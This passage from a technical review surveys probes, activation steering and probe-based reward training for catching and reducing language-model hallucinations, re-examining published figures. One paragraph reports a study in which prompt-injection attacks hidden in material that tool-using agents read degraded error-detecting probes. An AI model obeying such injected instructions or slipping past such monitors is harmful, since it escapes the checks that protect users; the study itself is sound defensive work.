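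The long-answer comparison may be unfair to semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much they differed in meaning. But a sentence about someone's career can continue truthfully in several ways, so the continuations can differ even when none is hallucinated. Farquhar and colleagues had already addressed this problem in long texts by first turning each claim into questions with a definite answer. Their version would have been slower, but it might have narrowed the gap with the probes.

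A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 can still raise many false alarms. At a threshold that flags 10% of genuine entities on LongFact, the LoRA probe caught 72% of hallucinated ones. If 100 of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, the probe would catch 72 of them and wrongly flag 90 genuine ones. More than half of its warnings would then be false alarms, although some of those might be errors in the labels.

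As a side effect, the adapters can change what the model writes. With a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities, the 8B model's output stayed almost the same and the AUROC was still 0.89. With weaker penalties, some models became more likely to admit uncertainty, although the researchers report this only as an anecdote.

Asking a model whether a sentence it had just written contained a hallucination worked fairly well on trivia (0.81 to 0.89) but poorly on long answers (0.58 to 0.68), and fine-tuning the model for this task barely helped.

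### Simple and complicated probes

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, asked whether detectors need to be more complicated than a logistic regression. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets of responses already labeled factual or hallucinated. The models read these responses but did not write them. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights reached an average AUROC of 0.952, and none of twelve more elaborate designs improved on it.

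They trace most of the signal to the difference between the two groups' average vectors,

*δ* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀

where *μ*₁ is the average for hallucinated responses and *μ*₀ the average for factual ones. Scoring each response only by its position along *δ* gave an AUROC of 0.834. When Lee and colleagues removed this direction from the vectors, detection fell to chance (0.499).

The second result is less informative than it looks because any dataset would produce it. Removing *δ* makes the two averages in the training data identical, so the best-fitting logistic regression gives every response the same score. A small neural network provides better evidence. It could have used differences other than a shift in the average, but its AUROC was within 0.002 of the logistic regression's in every test.

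Logistic regression also uses a single direction, *w*, so its higher score (0.952 versus 0.834) does not mean it found a second signal. Many dimensions vary together for reasons unrelated to hallucination, and training adjusts the probe's direction to reduce the effect of that noise. A standard statistical correction for correlated dimensions raised the score from 0.834 to 0.920, closing 73% of the gap.

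The signal was also spread widely across the network. A probe using only 100 randomly chosen neurons scored 0.840, and the 20 most useful neurons changed considerably when the researchers varied the training data. Cavus and colleagues had the same trouble identifying "hallucination neurons" in Gemma.

Salehmohamed and colleagues found, by contrast, that more complex probes did best, namely small transformers with access to every layer and token. They tested the probes on Llama 2 7B's answers to questions about reading passages, which they labelled automatically. The main labels were a second language model's verdicts, and another set came from matching the text against the expected answer. However, the simpler probes averaged the activations over all the tokens, which would dilute a signal concentrated in the exact answer, so the transformers may have done better mainly by finding the right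 token. A probe trained on a model's verdicts will also learn that model's systematic mistakes.

Changing the network's computation, as the LoRA adapters did, seems to help more than enlarging the classifier. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) used a lighter method. They inserted a few trainable vectors into the prompt, usually at the beginning, and trained them together with an ordinary linear probe without changing the model's weights. The AUROC on trivia rose from 0.76 to 0.86 in Qwen3 8B and from 0.76 to 0.87 in Qwen3 32B. The method beat a plain probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Training is much slower because the whole model has to run at every step, and the largest case took about 27 hours on one processor.

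### Sparse autoencoder features

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features from sparse autoencoders, the source of the familiarity features, also make better probes. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable property, so a probe built from a few of them might need fewer examples or be harder to mislead. The tests, mainly with Gemma 2 9B, covered 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

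For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, and asked whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to the options improved the test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered average performance.

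The features gave no average advantage in the harder conditions where they seemed most promising, such as when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language, they often generalised worse than a plain probe. Dropping features that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUROC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two of these tasks, but made the probe worse on a third.

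Few of these tasks resemble hallucination detection, so the study does not rule out an advantage for sparse autoencoders there, but it removes the main reason to expect one. Ferrando and colleagues' best feature for predicting wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.73, close to what Orgad and colleagues got from plain probes at the same position, though the models and questions differed. Sparse autoencoders may still help interpret a probe, since someone can look up what each feature responds to.

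### Falsehood, difficulty or format

A probe could achieve a high AUROC by recognising hard questions rather than false answers, because wrong answers tend to come from hard questions about unfamiliar things. A probe at the end of the question must work this way, since the model hasn't answered yet. In Llama 3 8B, such a probe scored 0.77 on trivia, not far below the 0.83 scored by a probe at the exact answer. Much of the second probe's success may therefore also come from recognising hard questions.

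One experiment does separate falsehood from difficulty. Orgad and colleagues had the probe choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question, which kept difficulty constant. Choosing the highest-rated answer improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried, by 30 to 40 points for some types of question where the model didn't consistently prefer the right answer, so the probe must have distinguished better answers from worse ones. The researchers present this as a diagnosis, not as a way to reduce errors.

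The probe may still be detecting successful recall rather than truth. Cheang and colleagues state in their paper's subtitle that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". A probe that detects recall would catch a birthplace guessed for an unfamiliar person, but it would miss an error based on a real association, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

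Probes also work on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues tested LoRA probes for five models on one another's answers, and the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probes were tested on their own model's answers. Larger models were better detectors regardless of which model had written the text. Mrykhin and Malykh likewise found that the size of the detecting model mattered more than whether it had written the answer. So these probes depend only in part on information about the writing model's knowledge that is available only inside that model. They may compare a claim with knowledge stored in the model reading it, or respond to signs in the text such as a suspiciously exact figure. Either method could be useful for detection without explaining why the writing model hallucinated.

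Probes also pick up features of a particular dataset. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the others, using a lenient measure that counted a perfectly reversed score as a success. Most results were above chance, but they rarely beat the model's own output scores, which need no training. Transfer was best between tasks requiring similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Mrykhin and Malykh used Gemma 3 12B, training on two of their three datasets and testing on the third. Plain probes scored between 0.51 and 0.57, and learned prompt vectors gave a clear improvement only on trivia, where they reached 0.63.

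The near-perfect results on supplied responses are especially fragile. Lee and colleagues found that the directions for their three datasets were almost at right angles to one another. In a small pilot with 817 examples, they also applied the direction learned from supplied responses to answers that Qwen2.5 7B had written itself. The AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. Response length explains little of the original score, but some other difference between the supplied factual and hallucinated responses could explain it. The AUROC of 0.952 is therefore almost no evidence of how well a probe would catch a model's own hallucinations.

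Probes can transfer when their training data resemble the intended use. On short trivia, the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below probes trained on trivia. On long answers, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers. Long answers may make better training data because they cover more kinds of statement, but labelling them is expensive.

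Detecting errors is harder when someone deliberately interferes with the model. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) studies models that act through software tools, for example in banking and travel tasks. Its probes predicted whether the model's next command would be wrong, which is a different error from a false statement. Bhandari and Lingthep trained the probes on normal runs, then tested them on normal runs and runs with three kinds of attack, such as malicious instructions hidden in the material the model was reading.

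No probe was significantly better than simple measures of uncertainty in the model's output. The worst result was for Qwen2.5 14B under an attack that tried to override its original instructions. The probe's AUROC was 0.43, meaning it tended to rate wrong commands as safer than right ones, while token entropy scored 0.76. But the probes were weak even on normal runs, where they also scored below token entropy. They had only about a thousand training examples across three models and read the last layer. The results are a reason to test probes under attack, but they are weak evidence of how a well-trained probe would perform.

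### Acting on the score

Detecting hallucinations lowers the error rate only if something acts on the probe's score, by withholding the answer, looking the fact up or, during training, rewarding the model for answers that the probe rates as safe. Obeso and colleagues tried the simplest option, withholding, on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Whenever any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped the model and output an abstention such as "I don't know".

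With the threshold at 0.5, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. The first two rows below are calculated from these figures. The third shows what would have happened if the system had withheld the same number of answers at random.

| | Attempted | Right | Wrong | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
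| Without the probe | 76.1% | 21.2% | 54.9% | 72.1% |
| With the probe | 19.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 49.6% |
| Random withholding | 19.1% | 5.3% | 13.8% | 72.1% |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones. Wrong answers fell by 45 percentage points, and withholding the same number of answers at random would have produced a fall of about 41 points. The probe's own contribution is clearer in the last column, where the share of attempts that were wrong fell by 22 points. This is an improvement over chance, though half of the remaining answers were still wrong.

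Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of right answers too great for practical use. The other four models showed the same pattern. Qwen2.5 7B went from attempting 79% of the questions to attempting 11%, and its accuracy on those attempts rose only from 5.5% to 11.3%. It could answer so few of the questions correctly that even a much better detector would have left few answers. The researchers did not report how semantic entropy or the model's output probabilities would have performed at the same coverage. Without that comparison, the test shows that a probe can make a model's answers more reliable, but not that using the model's internal activations was necessary.

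## Changing activations while the model answers

Withholding a suspicious answer can prevent an error, but it doesn't supply the right answer. Some researchers have therefore tried to change what a model computes as it answers, without retraining it. The two best-known methods, both from 2023, are Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, and DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers. Both raised early Llama models' scores on one benchmark, but DoLa's gains mostly disappeared in newer models. Later steering attempts have usually made models abstain more often, with little evidence that the models recalled more facts.

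### Shifting attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started from the observation that probes could recognise true answers far more often than LLaMA 7B gave them. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person. Each question comes with several true and several false answers. The method has four steps:

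1. Feed the model each question with one of its answers, record every attention head's output at the last token, and train a separate probe on each head.
2. Keep the *K* heads whose probes are most accurate. The best one reached 83%.
3. For each of these heads, find the direction *θ* from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. Measure the standard deviation *σ* of its outputs along that direction.
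4. While the model writes, add *ασθ* to each of these heads' outputs at every token.

Ignoring the MLP, a layer then computes

*x*(*ℓ* + 1) = *x*(*ℓ*) + Σₕ *Q*ₕ (*o*ₕ + *α* *σ*ₕ *θ*ₕ)

where *o*ₕ is a head's normal output and *Q*ₕ is the matrix that writes it to the residual stream. Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and *α* = 15. The added vector is the same for every question, so an engineer can store it permanently in the model at almost no computational cost.

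These are the results on TruthfulQA, as judged by fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The middle column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | True answers | Informative answers | Right choice among listed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 32% → 49% | 97% → 89% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 33% → 67% | 99% → 98% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
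| Vicuna | 56% → 89% | 93% → 84% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true but uninformative, and raising *α* made this reply more common. A rise in such replies could explain about 9 of the 33 points Vicuna gained, so most of the improvement was in the answers themselves. The smaller gains in the last column suggest that the method changed what the models wrote more than which answer they rated most likely.

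The gains were also smaller on other benchmarks. With the directions learned from TruthfulQA, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU's exam questions. On the first two, the model only had to choose between the true answer and a plausible false one written by GPT-4, so guessing would score 50%. None of these tests let the model abstain or make something up.

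Shifting activations along a random direction did almost nothing, which is good evidence that the chosen directions matter. The probe's own weights worked much less well as a direction than the difference between averages. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Their best probe for truthfulness had an AUROC of at least 0.96, but steering along it moved the models towards true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference between averages did. A probe's weights also correct for unrelated variation, so they are a poor choice of direction to add.

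### Subtracting an earlier layer's predictions

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, left the activations alone and changed how the model turns them into words. The name stands for "decoding by contrasting layers". For each new token, the method works as follows:

1. Use the logit lens to get predictions from several earlier layers.
2. Pick the earlier layer *M* whose predictions differ most from those of the last layer, *N*.
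3. Discard every token whose probability in the last layer is less than a tenth of the top token's. Give each remaining token *w* the score log *q*ₙ(*w*) − log *q*ₘ(*w*), where *q*ₙ and *q*ₘ are its probabilities in layers *N* and *M*.
4. Convert the scores back into probabilities.

Suppose a model is naming the capital of Washington state. An earlier layer gives Seattle 50% and Olympia 10%, and the last layer gives Seattle 50% and Olympia 40%. Olympia's probability has quadrupled while Seattle's has stayed the same, so DoLa gives Olympia 80% and Seattle 20%. DoLa assumes that early layers favor words that merely sound plausible and later layers add the facts.

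Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in four LLaMA models. The table below breaks down their results, with "I have no comment" counted as an abstention. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Abstained | False answers per question | False answers per attempt |
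|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 3% → 1% | 70% → 58% | 72% → 58% |
| LLaMA 13B | 7% → 2% | 61% → 51% | 66% → 52% |
| LLaMA 33B | 38% → 8% | 38% → 44% | 61% → 47% |
| LLaMA 65B | 19% → 5% | 50% → 46% | 62% → 48% |

All four models became more accurate on the questions they answered. But the 33B model attempted 92% of the questions instead of 62%, so it gave more false answers in total, and someone who wanted fewer hallucinations might have preferred the unmodified model.

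Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated the multiple-choice tests on ten models. They first corrected a scoring error in the original study, which had added up raw scores as if they were log-probabilities. This can favour answers of a certain length. On a measure of how much probability the model gives to the true answers, the correction cut LLaMA 7B's gain from 23 points to 11. Pythia 6.9B gained 15 points. Six other models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo families, gained at most 1 point, and the two Qwen 2 models lost 7 and 17. On FACTOR, a test of choosing the true continuation of a news article, LLaMA 7B gained 5 points, Pythia lost 3, and the other models changed by at most 1. Trying other settings did not help.

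DoLa's premise is only partly right. Attention heads extract facts in later layers, as Geva and colleagues found, but those layers also strengthen wrong answers. DoLa favors whichever candidate gained most between the two layers. If the last layers had raised Seattle from 10% to 50% and left Olympia at 40%, the same calculation would have given Seattle 83%. Huang and colleagues found that confident right and wrong answers both pull ahead in about the last 15% of layers. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers start rising at the same layer, in which case comparing that layer with an earlier one reveals little about which answer is true.

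The drop in abstentions is also puzzling. If late layers push models towards abstaining, as Nguyen and colleagues concluded, DoLa should amplify that push. Abstentions may have dropped because the prompt suggested the phrase "I have no comment". Chuang and colleagues observed that when a model copies a word from the prompt, it has usually settled on that word by the middle layers, so DoLa's subtraction would penalise such words.

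### Steering on medical questions

A team at a mechanistic interpretability hackathon tried to reduce hallucination with sparse autoencoder features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice medical questions, each with a student's proposed answer, and asked it to assess the answer. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer tends to fabricate reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. Classifiers trained on the features were only about 60% accurate. The model hallucinated on 26% of questions, and steering with one feature lowered this by almost 6%. The new rate would be about 20% if that figure is in percentage points, or about 24% if it is relative.

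The feature's label was "Medical imaging techniques and procedures", which has no obvious connection to whether the model knows an answer. At other strengths, the same feature raised the hallucination rate to as much as 75%. Another feature, about not recommending medical interventions, had helped the classifiers but only made hallucination worse here. The best result from several features and strengths may be largely due to chance. A more convincing test would choose the feature and strength in advance, compare the results with those from random features, and count false abstentions.

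Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, ran a larger test with such controls. They wanted models to spot urgent cases among 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard. Missing a hazard is not quite a hallucination, but the study counted both the errors that steering fixed and the right answers that it broke:

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
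|---|---|---|
| Setting medical concepts in a model built around them | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| The same with random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching activations at one layer | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Adding a difference of averages, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a difference of averages, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last method made a clear improvement, and it left three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. We would also need the model's false alarms on the harmless messages to tell whether it became more accurate or just flagged more messages as hazardous. The failure of the autoencoder features is weak evidence against such features in general, because the team trained the autoencoder on just these 400 cases and about 1,455 of its features were active on each token, which is far from sparse.

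Basu and colleagues contrast these results with a probe that identified hazards with an AUROC of 0.98, and conclude that the model's activations contain much more information about hazards than its answers reflect. The comparison probably overstates this gap, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished physician-written cases from real messages would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

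*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied errors on medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least 60% of ten attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. Such errors should have been easier to fix, and taking the majority answer of ten attempts did raise overall accuracy by 7.4 points on held-out questions. But none of 29 steering set-ups improved accuracy on 1,273 questions, and steering along the direction shared by all types of error lowered it by 12.1 points.

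A probe recognised these errors only modestly better than chance, which limits what steering could achieve. Liu also found that 88% of the error direction overlapped with the general difference between right and wrong reasoning, and argues that the model uses the same activations to solve the problem. An erasure test supports this: removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions did not lower it.

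### Why one vector moves every question

Let Δ be the margin by which a model favours answering over abstaining. Adding a small vector *αd* to the activations *h* changes the margin to approximately

Δ(*h* + *αd*) ≈ Δ(*h*) + *α* *g*(*h*) · *d*

where *g*(*h*) measures how sensitive the margin is to each dimension. If *g* is much the same for all questions, every margin moves by the same amount. Suppose the margins are 4 for a right answer, 1 for a hesitant wrong answer and 5 for a confident wrong one. A vector that subtracts 2 from each turns only the hesitant answer into an abstention. A vector that subtracts 4.5 removes the right answer too, and the confident error survives. Steering of this kind resembles a stricter threshold for answering and does not improve the model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

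Sadeghi and Becker's experiment on 4,000 questions about little-known and well-known entities fits this description. They compared each model's main answer with five further samples. Wrong answers counted as uncertain if at most two samples repeated them and as confident if at least four did, provided that no sample was right. The researchers then steered the models towards "unknown", using the difference in average activations between questions with no right answer among the six and the rest. Abstentions rose by these numbers of percentage points:

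| Original answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and wrong | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident and wrong | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Right | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain and wrong, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

This is one of the better results for steering. In Gemma, steering turned about 70 of 904 uncertain or confident wrong answers into abstentions and lost 5 of 644 right ones. But the confident errors, which are the most misleading, hardly changed, and the models did not become more accurate. On questions where at least one sample had been right, steering corrected 3–11% of the wrong answers, compared with 6–9% for a random direction.

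Other experiments show more clearly that steering models to abstain can hurt their performance on answerable questions. Itai and colleagues report that the direction that made Qwen3-4B abstain on questions about invented things also increased its false abstentions. *Dr. No* (2026) steers models that answer questions about images, and sparse autoencoder features gave the best balance on mathematics problems. On another set of questions, adding steering to a prompt that already encouraged abstention raised correct abstentions from 68% to 91% but cut correct answers to answerable questions from 76% to 44%. Steering with the unknown-entity feature and amplifying components that promote abstention had the same drawback.

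Changing activations can greatly affect how often a model declines to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that steering along a single confidence direction moved Gemma 3 27B's abstention rate between 7% and 66.5%. Kazei's steering of Qwen3-1.7B, however, mostly made the model sound more cautious without stopping it from answering.

The same vector can affect questions differently, because *g* can vary. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that effects varied widely between prompts and were often the opposite of the one intended. Steering worked better when the individual differences averaged into the vector pointed in similar directions. "Being wrong" may therefore be a poor target, since a missing fact and a misremembered one might change the activations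 in different ways.

### Side effects

Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to the target. Inference-Time Intervention made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. In Vicuna, the average loss per token rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about half. Sadeghi and Becker limited such damage by comparing directions at strengths that changed predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They note that this does not guarantee equal disruption on other tasks.

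*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering the second weakened the first. Similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. A truthfulness vector could therefore change a model's politeness even if it points in a different direction from the politeness vector.

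### Steering only when it should help

Conditional steering makes the size of the push depend on the question. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, developed a method called MERA, which trains a linear probe to predict the model's error from its activations. If the predicted error *w* · *h* is above a threshold *τ*, MERA adds the smallest vector that brings it down to the threshold:

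*v* = ((*τ* − *w* · *h*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

Otherwise it adds nothing. For example, if the predicted error is 0.7, the threshold is 0.3 and ‖*w*‖² is 4, then *v* is −0.1*w*. If the predicted error were 0.4, *v* would be a quarter of that, or −0.025*w*.

Lowering the probe's prediction does not necessarily make the answer right, so MERA also tests each of ten thresholds on separate questions with known answers. It keeps a threshold only if accuracy improves by more than

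√(ln(2*K* / *δ*) / 2*N*)

where *K* is the number of thresholds, *N* is the number of test questions and *δ* is the accepted risk of a false positive. With 500 questions and a 1% risk, the improvement must exceed 8.7 points. If no threshold passes, MERA leaves the model unsteered, which is what "abstention" means in the paper's subtitle.

The tests of MERA used six models of about 1 to 3 billion parameters, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so the method aimed at accuracy and the models could not abstain. MERA removed up to 87% of errors in spam detection and often helped with yes-or-no questions and sentiment. These tasks have only two or three labels, and some of the gains may come from correcting a bias toward one label. On MMLU, which is closer to factual recall, MERA improved 3 of 24 combinations of model, question set and scoring method, made 2 slightly worse and left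 19 unchanged. The calibration step prevented harm on MMLU mostly by blocking steering.

Sadeghi and Becker tried a simpler condition, steering the model only on questions that a probe flagged as likely to have no right answer. In Llama, abstentions on questions it had answered correctly then rose by 2 points instead of 7, while 65% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors remained. In Qwen, the rise fell from 3 points to 0.8, and 84% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors remained. In Gemma, unconditional steering had caused little rise to begin with. When both methods lost the same share of right answers, conditional steering produced more abstentions on uncertain errors than unconditional steering in all three models, with the largest difference in Qwen (25 points against 12).

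Conditional steering can work only as well as the detector that triggers it, and a system with a good detector could withhold the flagged answers instead. The detector doesn't have to read activations. Sadeghi and Becker required conditional steering to keep at least 80% of steering's benefit while causing no more than half its harm. The probe met this standard only in Qwen, and the entropy of the first answer token, which needs no access to the model's internals, met it only in Llama.

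## Training a model with probe scores as the reward

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so its effects end when the added vector is removed. Using a probe's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning has a more lasting effect because it changes the weights. The model writes several responses, each is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A program can easily score arithmetic, but checking the claims in a long biography takes a person or a model with web search. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained probes to replace that search. They report that their full system, which also monitors and corrects the model as it writes, reduced hallucinations in Google's Gemma 3 12B by 58%. Without the monitor, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims.

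### From claims to rewards

The "features" in the title are whatever the probes read from Gemma's activations, not sparse autoencoder features. The system works as follows:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in Gemma's answer, such as names, dates and citations.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags those that score at least 0.7.
3. Gemma sees the flagged claim in a separate prompt. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
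4. Two more probes grade the passage, one for corrections and the other for retractions.

In one published example, the model wrote that Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times. Its correction began "actually, let me check that" and gave the right number, seven. When the system runs "inline", it inserts the correction right after the false claim, and Gemma continues its answer from there.

The probes learned from about 5 million labeled claims. These came from about 77,000 answers that Gemma wrote to prompts from LongFact++, a fact-heavy set that Obeso and colleagues compiled. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, used web search to label 65% of the claims as supported and 23% as unsupported, and could not settle the other 12%. Prasad and colleagues count only the unsupported claims as hallucinations, whereas Obeso and colleagues also counted the unsettled ones.

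To train the grading probes, the researchers showed the original Gemma each of the 1.14 million unsupported claims, told it that a grader had flagged the claim, and asked for a response. Gemma kept 39% of the claims. Gemini rated only 15% of Gemma's corrections as successful, compared with 69% of its retractions, which suggests that Gemma usually lacked the right fact. On new examples, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.94, and the other three probes had 0.88.

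The reinforcement learning ran for 360 steps. At each step, Gemma wrote 32 responses to each of 1,024 flagged claims. The rewards were roughly

correction: *r* = *p*

retraction: *r* = 0.65 (*p* − *λ*)

where *p* is the relevant probe's estimate of the chance that the response succeeds. The factor of 0.65 favours corrections, which are harder. The adjustment *λ* rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the acceptable responses and falls when they make up less. If *λ* is 0.1, a retraction that the probe rates at 0.9 earns 0.52, so a correction is the better choice only if the probe would rate it above 0.52. The original Gemma also checks each response. Vague ones earn nothing and unreadable ones lose 0.2.

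Gemma learned to retract false claims, the easier skill, before it learned to correct them. By step 60, it successfully retracted 50% of the false claims that the monitor had flagged, up from 13%, but successful corrections had fallen from 4% to 3%. By step 360, successful retractions had fallen to 36% and successful corrections had risen to 17%.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that Gemini's web searches would have cost $344,064 for the same number of rewards (32,768 responses × 300 steps × $0.035), about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels for the grading probes. Gemini graded about 659,000 responses to produce them, which would cost about $23,000 at the same price. Including that cost reduces the ratio from 90 to 13. But the labels only need to be produced once, so further training runs with the same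 probes would be much cheaper.

### What makes up the 58%

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 prompts kept out of training, with Gemini again as the judge. This table, partly calculated from their published data, breaks down the reduction by source. The numbers are percentages of the false claims the original model made without a monitor.

| Source of the reduction | Original Gemma with monitor | Trained Gemma with monitor | Trained Gemma with monitor, best of 32 responses |
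|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own writing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Effect of the inserted passages on later text | 26 | 35 | 35 |
| Claims that the passages corrected or retracted | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 31 | 57 | 58 |

More than half of the 58% therefore did not require reinforcement learning. When each model wrote one response per flagged claim, training added about 26 points.

The original model made an average of 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained model made 15.8. Inserting the passages lowered this to 9.6. The passages rightly withdrew or corrected 3.1 of those claims, but they also wrongly withdrew or "corrected" 0.9 true ones, which the researchers count as new errors. That leaves 7.4 errors, a 58% reduction from the original model. But a retracted claim is still in the answer, and a reader who skims may miss the retraction. If we count every false claim that Gemini found in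 the text, the reduction is 45%, from 17.5 to 9.6.

The effect on later text is the largest part of the benefit and the hardest to interpret. An early correction may stop the model from building on an error, and several corrections may make the rest of the answer more cautious. The original Gemma got most of this effect though only about a fifth of its passages successfully dealt with the false claim, so the presence of the passages may matter more than their content. Inserting similar passages at random points, or a plain reminder to be careful, would show how much of the effect depends on finding the right claims.

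The 10% reduction is the clearest evidence that training changed the model itself, because the rewards applied only to passages about flagged claims, yet ordinary answers also improved. The share of claims that were false fell from 28% to 25%. The model made almost as many claims per answer as before training (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it did not improve simply by saying less. With the best-of-32 passages inserted, it made 59.1 claims per answer, of which 16% were false.

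### The monitor's accuracy and the side effects

When the system ran inline, 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were false (its precision), and it flagged 56% of all the false claims (its recall). The trained model corrected 22% of the false claims the monitor found, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. The system therefore acceptably corrected only about 12% of the false claims in the text.

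Some of those corrections replaced a specific falsehood with a general statement. In one randomly chosen example, the model had cited an invented 2010 study about cancer cells. Its correction attributed the finding to numerous studies, and Gemini counted the claim as fixed. Such changes make an answer more accurate but do not show that the model recalled a missing fact.

After training, the model also maintained almost none of the true claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged, while the original Gemma maintained 29–44% of them. This is unsurprising, since the rules did not reward maintaining a claim. The damage was small because the monitor wrongly flagged fewer than one claim per answer, about 2% of the claims that Gemini had not judged false. On a subject where the monitor was less precise, the model would give up more true claims.

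A wrong retraction near the start can also ruin an answer. When a user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model began to discuss it and then said it had never heard of the case. For the rest of the answer, it kept describing the case and retracting what it had written. The researchers found this kind of failure in about 3% of answers.

On nine of ten standard benchmarks, the trained model scored within a point of the original. On MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge in the group, its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Prasad and colleagues describe performance as similar on all ten, but MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point drop is unlikely to be chance. Some of the other comparisons are weak evidence that the model kept its abilities. The original Gemma scored only 23.3 on a mathematics benchmark where Google reports 83.8, so the test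 set-up may have missed some loss of ability.

Gemini also compared answers from the two models without the monitor on accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. It rated the trained model's answers better 50.9% of the time, so the 10% reduction in false claims made little difference to the overall ratings.

### How much depends on interpretability

Gemini produced the labels for the probes and also judged the results. Gemma could therefore learn any systematic mistake in Gemini's labels through the probes, and the evaluation would count it as an improvement. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but gave no error rate. An evaluation by human judges, or at least by a different model, would be more convincing.

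The probes did better than Gemma's ratings of its own responses. When the researchers sampled 256 responses from the original model for each flagged claim, choosing by probe score raised the success rate from 17% to 34%, while choosing by Gemma's ratings raised it only to 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more, and fine-tuning it on the data for the correction probe raised successful corrections by only 2–4 points. The researchers did not repeat either experiment with the final system, so both are weak comparisons.

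They did not compare the system with a model trained to abstain or one with retrieval. Retrieval is an obvious alternative because the labels came from web searches, and giving Gemma the same search tool might have prevented more errors. Methods that base rewards only on answers, such as *TruthRL* (2025), also already existed. The 58% therefore does not show that reading activations works better than ordinary methods. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) combines internal signals with retrieval by using the signals to reward a retrieval system.

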